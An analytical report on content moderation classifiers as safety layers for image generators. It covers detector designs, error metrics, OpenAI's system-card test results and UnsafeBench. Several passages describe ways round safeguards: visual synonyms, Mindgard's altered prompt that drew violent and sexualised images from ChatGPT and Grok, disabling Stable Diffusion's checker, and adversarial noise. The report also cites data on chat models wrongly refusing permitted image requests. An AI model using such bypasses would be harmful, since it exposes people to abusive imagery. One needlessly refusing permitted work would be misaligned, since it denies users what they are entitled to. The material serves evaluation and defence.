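# Content moderation classifiers as a safety layer for generative AI

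## What a content detector does and how it is measured

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a set of rules and then removing, hiding or labelling it. It developed on websites that publish what their users post. Human reviewers did much of the early work. They judge context well, but they cannot keep up with the volume, and some developed post-traumatic stress after long exposure to abuse and violence. Platforms gave more and more of the initial sorting to software. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes software as far faster than people and easier to scale, but more likely to make mistakes, both by passing harmful material and by removing acceptable material.

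A company that runs a chatbot or an image generator produces new text and pictures within seconds of a user's request, usually without a reviewer seeing them first. The company can train its model to avoid harmful outputs, but that training sometimes fails, so many companies add a detector to check both users' requests and the model's outputs. A detector is any automated system that labels content as allowed or not allowed.

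Detectors differ widely in how much they cover. A specialist detector recognises a fixed list of harms, from one (such as nudity) to about a dozen. A general multimodal judge is a general-purpose model that reads text and images. It has not been fine-tuned for moderation, so its operator gives it a written policy to apply. These designs tend to miss different kinds of harmful content, and a single accuracy figure can hide that difference.

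### Where detectors sit

An input filter is a detector that checks a user's request before the model generates anything. It can be as simple as a blocklist, a list of forbidden words and names. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers an image generator now several generations old, mentions both blocklists and trained text classifiers. Uploaded photographs make the job harder, because a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can add up to a harmful request, such as a portrait of a politician with the words "put him in handcuffs". To find malicious edits like this, the safety layers described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* include a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt.

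The next safeguard is the generating model's own refusal. Developers train language models to decline some requests. This involves no separate detector, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. Diffusion image generators, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, cannot decline in words. In the DALL·E 3 system, ChatGPT took the user's request and wrote the detailed prompt for the image model. It could decline to write the prompt, or change the request, for example by removing a public figure's name.

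An output classifier is a detector that checks what the model has produced, before or while the user sees it. Checking while the user sees the output is mostly for text, which appears word by word, since an image generator can hold back a finished picture until the check is complete. Microsoft runs both the prompts and the outputs of the language models it hosts through a set of classifiers, and lets some customers set the strictness for each separately. Video needs more checks per item. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI's video service passes frames, audio transcripts and text descriptions of scenes through its safety models.

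Finally, a provider can act on the account. A user who has forty slightly different prompts blocked in one evening appears to be trying to get round the filter, which a single blocked prompt would not show. Microsoft scores customers of its Azure OpenAI service for such patterns, based on how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Flagged material may then go to an automated reviewer, which can be a language model, and authorised employees may review it if the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem. It can suspend access if the abuse is severe or continues. Some customers with confidential data are exempt from human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for them.

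Human reviewers therefore see only a small share of the content that the automated stages process. That share grows as those stages pass on more false alarms.

### What a check on the output can catch

An input filter has to predict from a prompt what the picture will show, and prompts are often a poor guide. During adversarial testing of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found that testers could get past text checks with what it called visual synonyms, harmless words for things that look like forbidden ones. A request for "red liquid", for example, produces a picture that looks like blood, just as a request for blood would. Adding words to a blocklist doesn't fix this for long, because there are endless substitutes and most are ordinary words that a filter can't block without refusing many innocent requests.

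Users choose visual synonyms to get a forbidden image, but a model can also produce harmful images that nobody asked for. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images from prompts with no sexual content, such as one for a person enjoying a picnic in a park. The problem was most pronounced in images of women. The same version sometimes drew recognisable public figures when the user had named nobody. In an analysis of more than 100,000 requests from the trial period, OpenAI counted about 3,500 images that contained public figures, some requested and some not. It responded by extending its blocklist and adding an output classifier that detects and removes such images after generation. Only the classifier could catch the unrequested ones, because their prompts contained nothing to block.

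A prompt that a text detector marks as unsafe can also produce a safe picture. To train an output classifier for sexual images, OpenAI first labelled its training pictures by running a text detector on their prompts. The labels were unreliable, partly because safe pictures from flagged prompts were fairly common. An operator who checks only the prompt will therefore block some requests that would have produced safe pictures.

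Output checks also have gaps. They run after the operator has paid for the generation, and they examine the finished item, which may not show what the user wants it for. A convincing bank statement looks the same whether it illustrates a textbook or supports a loan application. This kind of risk, which comes from what an image enables rather than what it depicts, is called functional visual harm, and the conversation that led to the image may be the best evidence of it. OpenAI presents Sora 2's output stage as a backstop for requests that have already got past the input stage, which seems the right way to view the two stages.

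### Kinds of detector, in the order they appeared

The oldest method, hash matching, finds copies of known images without judging their content. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The operator computes the hash of each incoming image and compares it with the hashes of images that reviewers have already confirmed as illegal or forbidden. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes entirely if one pixel changes, so services use perceptual hashes, which summarise the coarse pattern of light and dark. A resized or recompressed copy has nearly the same perceptual hash as the original, and the program counts hashes that differ only slightly as a match. The method gives very few false alarms and takes little compute. It can only find copies, so it misses newly generated images, and in generative systems it is mainly useful for checking what users upload. OpenAI's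 *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page last updated in May 2026, still lists hash matching alongside classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists.

To recognise something new, a detector has to generalise from examples. NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector from 2019, is typical of the early neural networks that developers trained to detect one harm. The version that researchers usually test is a convolutional network, which builds up from edges and textures to larger shapes. Its training set contained roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images, according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its output separates the explicit pictures from the others. The trained network then gives each new image a score for "explicit", and a companion model marks the explicit areas. Because the network learns only from those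 labelled examples, developers who want it to detect another harm have to collect a new set and train it again.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, cut the number of examples that developers needed. It was trained on pairs of images and captions, and it converts any image or text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training moves the arrow for each image towards the arrow for its caption, so that images and phrases with related meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

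The safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 uses this measure. It stores embeddings for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". It computes the CLIP embedding of each new picture and blocks the picture if that embedding is closer to any stored one than a preset limit allows. The stored concepts concern sexual content, so the checker is unlikely to block a picture of a beheading.

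Q16, also from 2022, uses the same space differently. Its developers converted two phrases, roughly "this image is positive" and "this image is negative", into embeddings. They then adjusted the numbers in both embeddings, whether or not the result still corresponded to readable words, until the pair best separated the morally positive from the morally negative pictures in a labelled collection of 2,941. Q16 gives each new image the label of the nearer embedding. It covers a much wider range of harms than NudeNet did, with under 2% as many labelled pictures, because CLIP had already learned most of what there was to learn about the content of pictures. However, the label "morally negative" is vague. It is not a category in anyone's content policy, and Qu and colleagues had to work out from the training data which harms it was supposed to include.

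A third use of CLIP omits the text encoder. Developers freeze the image encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings. OpenAI built DALL·E 3's output classifier for sexual images this way.

Guard models, which came next, are language models, or models that take both images and text, fine-tuned for moderation. Meta's Llama Guard (December 2023) is the best-known early example and handles only text. The operator gives it a list of harm categories with definitions, followed by the conversation to check, and the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", adding the category if the content is unsafe. Like any language model, it assigns a probability to each word it might output next, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. LlavaGuard (2024) extended the approach to images and also outputs a written reason for its classification. Google's ShieldGemma 2 (2025) outputs yes or no to whether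 an image breaks a stated policy. Some guard models use only the categories they were trained on, while others also accept a policy that the operator supplies at run time.

Writing out an answer takes longer than computing one score, so developers of detectors that write answers try to shorten them. Xu and colleagues changed the vocabulary of their own image guard model so that each category name became a single unit of output instead of several, which cut the running time by about 18%. The model can return a label alone or with an explanation, depending on the prompt.

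A general multimodal judge works from the same kind of prompt without the fine-tuning, but turning it into a detector takes care. Qu and colleagues, who tested the now-superseded GPT-4V and two smaller open models, wrote three prompts. The first asked only whether the image was safe, the second added the definition of the harm category, and the third also told the model to set aside its own idea of what is unsafe. They gave each model all three prompts for every image and took the majority verdict. Because the models often replied in long sentences, the researchers trained a small text classifier to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. They counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe" because they reasoned that the image had triggered the model's own safeguards. Changing only the wording of the prompt noticeably changed GPT-4V's overall result. A judge that answers in words also gives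 the operator no score to adjust, unless the operator can read the probabilities behind the words or asks for a numerical rating.

The tools from before 2025, which include NudeNet, Q16, the Stable Diffusion checker, the first version of Llama Guard, LlavaGuard and GPT-4V, are now outdated, but they still matter because much of the published testing used them. Newer designs have not fully replaced older ones. Sora 2, for example, pairs specialist classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a multimodal reasoning model OpenAI custom-trained on its policies. Under the definitions here, the second component is a guard model, even though it reasons much like a general judge. Many operators don't run any of these models themselves. They send content to a moderation API, a hosted detector such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint or Amazon Rekognition, and get back scores by harm category.

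Detectors of every design are trained on one body of material and used on another, and the difference between the two is called distribution shift. NudeNet's developers trained it on real photographs, so its training data largely lacked the oil-painting styles and four-picture grids that are common among generated images.

### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most detectors give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, that rises as the item looks more likely to be harmful. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed harmful items and blocked harmless ones requires a better detector.

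Microsoft gives its customers a coarser version of the same control. Its classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm sort items into four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. The written definitions leave much to judgement. In the violence category for images, surgical treatment counts as safe, an autopsy as medium and dismemberment as high. Among sexual images, "nudity in artwork" is low and "soft nudity in artwork" is medium, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which description fits an image.

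Different users need different thresholds. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a medical educator, who needs accurate anatomy that a generic filter might flag as explicit, with a parental control system, which needs a much stricter filter. An adjustable threshold can help, but if a detector gives an anatomical drawing and a pornographic picture the same score, any threshold that allows the drawing also allows the pornographic picture.

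Researchers measure a detector by running it on items that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Because precision is calculated on a mix of harmful and harmless items, unlike recall and the false positive rate, it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

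The base rate has a larger effect than most people expect. A hypothetical service produces 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. Its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 900 harmful images and raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%. Eleven out of twelve users whose images it blocks did nothing wrong, and a human reviewer checking the flagged images will mostly see harmless ones. Precision is low because the 1% error rate, though small, applies to harmless images, which outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

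To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless image in 1,110. The other way to raise precision is to raise the base rate. If an earlier check that uses less compute removes the obviously innocent images, and 5% of what remains is harmful, the same detector with the same error rates reaches a precision of about 83%. This is why operators build cascades, in which a detector that uses little compute examines everything and passes only suspicious items to one that uses more.

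Many papers report F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high. Qu and colleagues chose it because it accounts for false positives as well as misses. Like precision, however, it depends on the base rate, and test sets contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does. About 40% of the usable images in their collection are unsafe. On that mix, the invented detector above would score an F1 of 0.94, but on the invented traffic it would score 0.15. A reader therefore cannot assume that a benchmark F1 will hold on a live service. OpenAI similarly cautions that its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 used prompts designed to produce violations, so the results do not show how often such prompts arise in real use.

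F1 also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. Q16 missed about twice as large a share of hateful images as GPT-4V, but it had a higher F1 because GPT-4V raised many more false alarms. An operator worried about hate symbols reaching the public might reasonably prefer GPT-4V despite its lower F1.

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect ordering. It is useful for comparing versions of a detector during development, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many people the deployed version will wrongly block.

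All of these measures treat the human labels as correct, although labellers can disagree. UnsafeBench reports that three of its researchers labelled the images using written definitions and reached only "moderate" agreement, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the detector errors counted in the tables are presumably cases on which reasonable people disagree.

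### What an average conceals

Even with perfect labels, using one figure for all harms can lead to choosing the wrong detector. In a set of 1,000 harmful images, 900 might show nudity and 100 might be forged documents. Detector A has a recall of 95% on nudity and 10% on forgeries, while detector B has a recall of 80% on both. A catches 855 nude images and 10 forgeries, for an overall recall of 86.5%. B catches 720 nude images and 80 forgeries, for an overall recall of 80%. A has the higher overall recall but misses 90 of the 100 forgeries, while B misses 20.

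The overall figure is an average weighted by each category's share of the test set. Weighting the categories equally lowers A's average to 52.5% and leaves B's at 80%, so the ranking reverses. Neither weighting is inherently correct, because a forged passport may do more or less damage than a nude painting, regardless of how many of each the test set contains. It is safer to report recall for each category, along with the number of items behind it, since a recall of 10% on ten images means the detector caught only one.

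Categories missing from the test do not lower the average, so Detector A would score 95% on a test set without forged documents. Qu and colleagues compared detectors only on the harms that each one's documentation or training data covers, and left the other cells of their results blank. This is fair to the developers of a nudity detector, who did not claim that it could find hate symbols. But if an operator installs that detector as its only safeguard, nothing in the system is designed to catch the harms left blank.

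Averages can also hide failures within a category. While developing the DALL·E 3 classifier for sexual images, OpenAI collected 64 difficult positives, many of them pictures in which only a small area was offensive. The first version of the classifier caught 1 of the 64, even though its AUC on one of the larger test sets was already above 98%. The team then made artificial training examples by pasting part of a sexual image into a harmless one. They also pasted harmless pieces into other images so that the classifier could not just learn to detect pasting. Recall on the difficult set rose from 48% before this step to 64%, while AUC on the main test set barely changed, from 95.7% to 95.6%. Scoring three overlapping crops of each picture and keeping the highest score raised recall on the difficult set to 78%.

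## How OpenAI guards image generation, and two image incidents of 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into GPT-4o, the language model behind the chatbot at the time. It could produce photorealistic pictures, alter uploaded photographs and put readable text into images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) warns that, without controls, the generator could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or draw instructions for making weapons. The addendum and two later system cards describe the safeguards in enough detail to show how they changed. They also contain test results, but OpenAI chose the prompts, ran the tests and used automated graders to score the results.

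### The layers in 2025

The chat model first reads the user's message and can decline to call the image tool. If it does call the tool, text and image classifiers check the request and can stop the generation. After the image is generated, OpenAI runs it through classifiers for child sexual abuse material and through what it calls a safety-focused reasoning monitor. The monitor is a custom-trained multimodal guard model, like the one in Sora 2.

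The policies help explain why OpenAI wanted a model that reasons, since a detector that only recognises swastikas or famous faces cannot apply them. OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional pictures but tried to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts. It allowed hateful symbols in educational or critical settings, as long as the picture did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. With DALL·E, it had tried to keep public figures out of pictures altogether, but it now applied its rules on erotic, violent and hateful content to pictures of them instead. Some abuse cannot be detected from the picture and the prompt alone. OpenAI conceded, for example, that users might bully someone with an image whose meaning only the victim would understand.

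OpenAI also checked uploaded photographs. At launch it did not let users edit photorealistic pictures of children, so it built a classifier that sorts uploads into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else. It tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults. About a fifth of the images it labelled as children belonged in another group. As a result, the tool might refuse to edit photographs of younger-looking adults.

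### What the 2025 tests measured

OpenAI used three sets of prompts. The first came from external red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to obtain forbidden images by hand, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into a repeatable test. OpenAI generated the second set, thousands more conversations, automatically from its own policies. The third set was text prompts meant to resemble real use.

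For each set, OpenAI reported how often the system did not produce a forbidden image (a safe outcome) and how often it did not refuse a request that the policies allow. The table converts the second figure into a rate of wrong refusals. "Filters" are the systems that block prompts and outputs, and "refusals" are requests the chat model itself declines.

| Prompts | Safe outcomes, filters only | Safe outcomes, filters and refusals | Wrong refusals, filters only | Wrong refusals, filters and refusals |
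|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatically generated | 96.9% | 97.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Resembling real use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

OpenAI did not publish results with the filters switched off, so the comparison shows how much the chat model's refusals added to the filters, but not how much the filters themselves achieved. The miss rate is also unknown, because OpenAI did not report how many requests in each set were forbidden. For example, if half of the red teamers' requests were forbidden, the 4.5% of unsafe outcomes with filters alone would mean that 9% of the forbidden requests succeeded.

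On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals raised the rate of safe outcomes by 1.6 percentage points and the rate of wrong refusals by 8.5. It is unclear whether OpenAI calculated both rates over the same conversations. If it did, the model refused about five permitted requests for every forbidden image it prevented. That seems a poor trade, although permitted requests in an adversarial set probably look much more suspicious than ordinary ones. On the prompts resembling real use, both rates rose by only 0.3 points.

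Surprisingly, the system produced forbidden images more often on the prompts from real use than on those written by people trying to break it. If 7% of ordinary requests produced forbidden images, ChatGPT would have been producing them on an enormous scale, so the real-use set probably contains a far larger share of sensitive requests than ordinary traffic does. OpenAI says that it took examples from across its safety categories and that this made the set representative of production, but the two claims seem hard to reconcile.

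The effect of the refusals also varied by type of harm. On the red teamers' prompts for erotic content, refusals raised safe outcomes from 97.1% to 97.9% and wrong refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%. For violent, abusive or hateful images, safe outcomes rose from 91.4% to 95.2%, but wrong refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, or about one permitted request in five. The policies depend most on context in those areas, which may be why the chat model wrongly refused so many requests. The red teamers' set for illicit instructions had only 25 examples, too few to support much of a conclusion. OpenAI reported 99.9% safe outcomes for that set, which cannot be a simple proportion of 25 examples.

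### Images 2.0 and the overlap between two checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which safety classifiers screen each request before it reaches the image system. The reasoning monitor, which the 2025 addendum mentions only as a check on outputs, now also examines the text and pictures that go into the generator.

The new test was more informative than the old one. OpenAI collected 3,112 images that the generator had produced from prompts designed to break its policies. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and its consensus was that 685 (22.0%) violated policy. OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 each layer would have caught on its own. It reported the total for each layer, the number that only the prompt check caught and the number that both missed, and the other counts can be calculated from these by subtraction.

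| | Image check caught | Image check missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check caught | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt check missed | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image check had a recall of 87.3%, the prompt check 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. A prompt can reveal a purpose that the finished image does not show, and the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed.

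Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which can reason and search the web before it generates an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, and only 6.7% of its images in the test violated policy. The prompt check caught 47.8% of the violating images and the image check caught 76.9%. Together they caught 87.5% and missed 12.5%, compared with a miss rate of 3.9% in the standard mode. I think the detectors missed more in thinking mode because the requests that a more careful generator still gets wrong are probably the ones whose harm is hardest to recognise.

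The share of safe outcomes does not show this difference. It was 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode, because thinking mode gave the detectors fewer forbidden images to miss. The measure also ignores false alarms, so a system that blocked every picture would score 100%. The grader accepted 2,427 of the 3,112 standard-mode images, but OpenAI did not report how many of those its detectors would have blocked, and it published no rate of wrong refusals to compare with the 2025 figures. Even with a consensus of ten judgements, a forbidden image that both the grader and the monitor failed to recognise would be counted as safe.

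OpenAI also asked a bioweapons expert to examine images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and the expert found a few accurate enough to be possibly useful. The monitor now applies an image-specific policy on biological risk to everything that enters or leaves the generator. OpenAI tested it on 772 images but reported only that its recall and precision were comparable to those of the company's text systems.

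### Images 2.5

For Images 2.5, released later in 2026, OpenAI replaced the first-stage safety classifiers with policy checks that use a language model. OpenAI also says the monitor is trained to reason about a prompt's intent as well as content policies. Both changes should help with innocently worded requests, but OpenAI published no separate test of either.

The two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, showed the user a forbidden image in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases on a new set of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. The April figure for Images 2.0 was 0.9%. The prompts or the grading had presumably changed since then, so results from different cards are not comparable.

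Some of the improvements within categories rest on very few images. The rate for extremism fell from 2.56% to zero. These percentages fit a set of 39 prompts, which would make the whole improvement one image. The rate for sexual content fell from 2.07% to 0.52% with Sunburst, which fits a drop from four images to one in a set of 193 prompts. The rate for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing rose slightly, from 2.45% to 2.86% with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare, and was the highest of any category for both.

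The categories also differ in how much they depend on blocking. Sunburst produced a safe picture for about 10% of the sexual prompts, and the system blocked 89%. For political prompts, 90% led to safe pictures and 9% were blocked. A failure of the blocking layers would therefore matter far more for sexual content. As in April, OpenAI gave no rate of wrong refusals.

That omission matters more as use grows. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, and CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports OpenAI's own count of about 4 billion images a week. If that corresponded to 4 billion permitted requests, even the lowest wrong-refusal rate in the 2025 tests, 0.4%, would mean about 16 million wrong refusals a week.

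### The Mindgard request

In May 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems by trying to make them break their own rules, told OpenAI that ChatGPT would produce violent and sexualised images in response to a harmless-looking request. Its researchers had slightly altered a prompt that people were sharing widely for its funny results. The BBC reported the finding in June, and Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reprints its account. The BBC saw the researchers' prompting method and some of the resulting images. One showed a dead young woman covered in blood, another showed a frightened young woman tied up and gagged, and others contained nudity.

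According to Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, the request did not specify what the images should show. Unlike a visual synonym, which still describes a particular picture, it gave an input filter no description to compare with a policy. The filter could block the wording once somebody had reported it, but this would have the same weaknesses as any blocklist. The 77.2% recall of OpenAI's prompt check in April was measured on prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images, so it is weak evidence of how the check would handle such a request.

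Mindgard says it received only an automated reply in May. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to bypass. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", and the BBC understood that it was also adding measures to discourage the model from generating images in response. The researchers said further small changes to the request still produced disturbing pictures. They also said they could still make nude deepfakes of real people by a different method after OpenAI reported fixing an earlier one.

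OpenAI says it checks finished pictures before users see them, so that check must in some sense have failed for these images to appear. The monitor may have failed to detect what the pictures showed. It may have detected the content but classified it as permissible fiction, in which case the fault lay in the policy or in how the monitor applied it. Or the check may not have run properly on those requests.

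The earlier layers are just as hard to assess from outside. The check on the image tool's input may have missed a detailed description of a gruesome scene that the chat model wrote from the short request, or it may have had almost nothing to detect because the gruesome subject came only from the image generator. ChatGPT gave the pictures titles, including "Grim crime scene aftermath", so at some point the system produced text that described the content fairly well, but the BBC report does not establish whether that happened before or after the safety checks. To locate the failure, an outsider would need the text that reached the image tool and the monitor's result for each picture, and OpenAI has published neither. The BBC report names the chatbot's language model, GPT-5.4, but not the image generator, and does not say how many attempts the researchers made.

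That count matters because a low failure rate does not protect well against repeated attempts. If 0.9% of attempts produced a forbidden image that the filters missed, as in the April test, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one. A month later, Mindgard reported that the same request worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a video of the researchers demonstrating this, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Its findings are plausible, and the BBC saw enough to support the main one, but the company sells this kind of testing and no independent group has published a success rate.

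### Open models and filters that users can remove

ChatGPT and Grok generate images on their companies' servers, so those companies decide which checks run. Developers of open models publish the trained model, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it.

An output classifier protects people only where an operator runs it. The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion is a separate program, so someone who runs the generator on their own computer can disable the checker by changing a line or two of code, without affecting the generator. A better checker would not help, because the user it is meant to stop could disable it too.

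OpenAI's April test gives a rough idea of how much protection is lost without filters. With its filters in place, 0.9% of the images from adversarial prompts would have reached the user as undetected violations. Without them, the figure would have been 22.0%, about 25 times as high. The ratio for an open model could be quite different, since it depends on what the generator produces and which filters the operator would otherwise have used.

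A website that hosts open models can check requests and pictures on the pages it runs and remove models from its catalogue, but it cannot add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded. Developers have one safeguard that stays with the model, which is to remove harmful pictures from the training data. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to do this with its own data. An open model trained this way would be worse at producing such pictures even with every filter gone, at least until someone fine-tuned it on the missing material.

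## Detecting nudity, violence and hate in generated images

Outside researchers cannot test ChatGPT's image monitor separately, but they can test detectors that anyone can download or call over the internet. These detectors perform much better on some types of harm than on others, and hate is usually among those they detect worst.

### UnsafeBench

By 2024 many developers were filtering generated images with detectors built for photographs, although nobody had thoroughly compared how those detectors performed on the two kinds of image. Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to make that comparison. They took 11 categories of unsafe image from an early content policy for DALL·E, turned the definitions into 158 search terms, and searched two sources: LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of images that people had made mostly with Stable Diffusion.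 After they labelled the results and discarded images they could not judge, 10,146 remained. The work was published as an ACM conference paper in October 2025, but the detectors in it are older, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The five specialist detectors were NudeNet, Q16, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded. NSFW_Detector detects adult content and was trained on images from the web. MultiHeaded has a separate small classifier for each of several harms and was trained only on generated images. The general models were GPT-4V and two small open models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The table gives the F1 score for six of the 11 categories, with a dash where a detector is not meant to cover the harm.

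| Detector | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.475 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | – | – | 0.292 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.785 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.738 | – | – | 0.449 | – | – |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.189 | 0.590 | 0.210 |
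| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.615 | 0.368 | 0.333 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.423 |

Most of the scores for sexual images lie between 0.74 and 0.85. For hateful images, the best detector, Q16, scored only 0.533. It missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%, which would make it unusable as an automatic block on most services. Both detectors missed the same 58 hateful images, including a tattooed swastika and the "Happy Merchant", a widely circulated antisemitic caricature. Blocking every image that either detector flagged would not have stopped these.

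Researchers who wanted broad coverage at low cost often combined two specialized classifiers, using Q16 for most harms and NudeNet for nudity. The pair scored 0.665 across the categories they cover. GPT-4V scored 0.709 across all 11 categories, but cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per 1,000 images.

### Why generated images were harder

Splitting the results by source shows which detectors had trouble with generated pictures.

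| Detector and category | F1 on web images | F1 on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker, sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector, sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet, sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V, sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| MultiHeaded, sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA, sexual | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| Q16, violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V, violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |
| Q16, hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
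| GPT-4V, hate | 0.556 | 0.254 |

Distribution shift explains much of the difference in scores between web and generated images. NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on web images and scored lower on generated ones, while MultiHeaded was trained on generated images and scored higher on them. Distribution shift doesn't explain why LLaVA also scored much higher on generated images. Every detector that covers hate, including MultiHeaded, scored lower on hate in generated images. F1 depends on the base rate, so part of that drop may only be due to the searches finding fewer hateful images on Lexica.

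To find the cause of the errors, Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by similarity. The generated nudes that the detectors missed were often in a painterly style or appeared as one of several small pictures in a grid. To test both features, the team took photographs that the detectors had correctly flagged as sexual or violent, used Stable Diffusion to repaint each one as an oil painting at six strengths, and made grid versions with 4, 9 and 16 cells. After removing versions in which the content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 variations. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the paint effect got stronger and the number of grid cells increased.

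The experiment used only seventeen photographs, but it is more convincing than the comparison between collections because the subject of each picture stayed the same. The grid result fits OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 3, whose first classifier missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. The painting result depends partly on policy. Qu and colleagues labelled images by what they show, whatever the style, and they acknowledge that it is an open question whether a painted version remains unsafe. An operator that allows nude paintings would count some of these misses as correct decisions.

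At least one supplier has worked on the problem of style. In February 2024, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced an update to Rekognition that recognises animated and illustrated content and adds 26 labels (AWS, 2024).

Generated images were also easier to disguise. Qu and colleagues added noise to images, too faint for a person to notice, that was calculated to make each detector misclassify them. The strongest of their three methods fooled every specialist detector almost every time. Under the same attack, LLaVA still classified 71% of the web images correctly, but only 59% of the generated ones. Calculating the noise requires the detector's weights. An attacker has those for an open detector, but not for a hosted one such as GPT-4V, which the team left out of the test.

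### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues used 80% of their images to fine-tune LLaVA into a guard model called PerspectiveVision. Like Llama Guard, it works from a list of categories that the operator puts in the prompt. To make the model follow the list instead of memorising which images were unsafe, the team varied the categories in the training prompts. Some prompts paired an unsafe image with a list that omitted its category, and the correct answer was then "safe".

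PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844 on the remaining 20% of the images, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. Part of that lead may come from learning how three particular people label images, since the same three labelled both the training and the test images. The lead was much smaller on five outside collections. Qu and colleagues report average scores of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but the individual scores they list average 0.815 and 0.789. The gap was widest on a collection of 800 generated images, where PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577.

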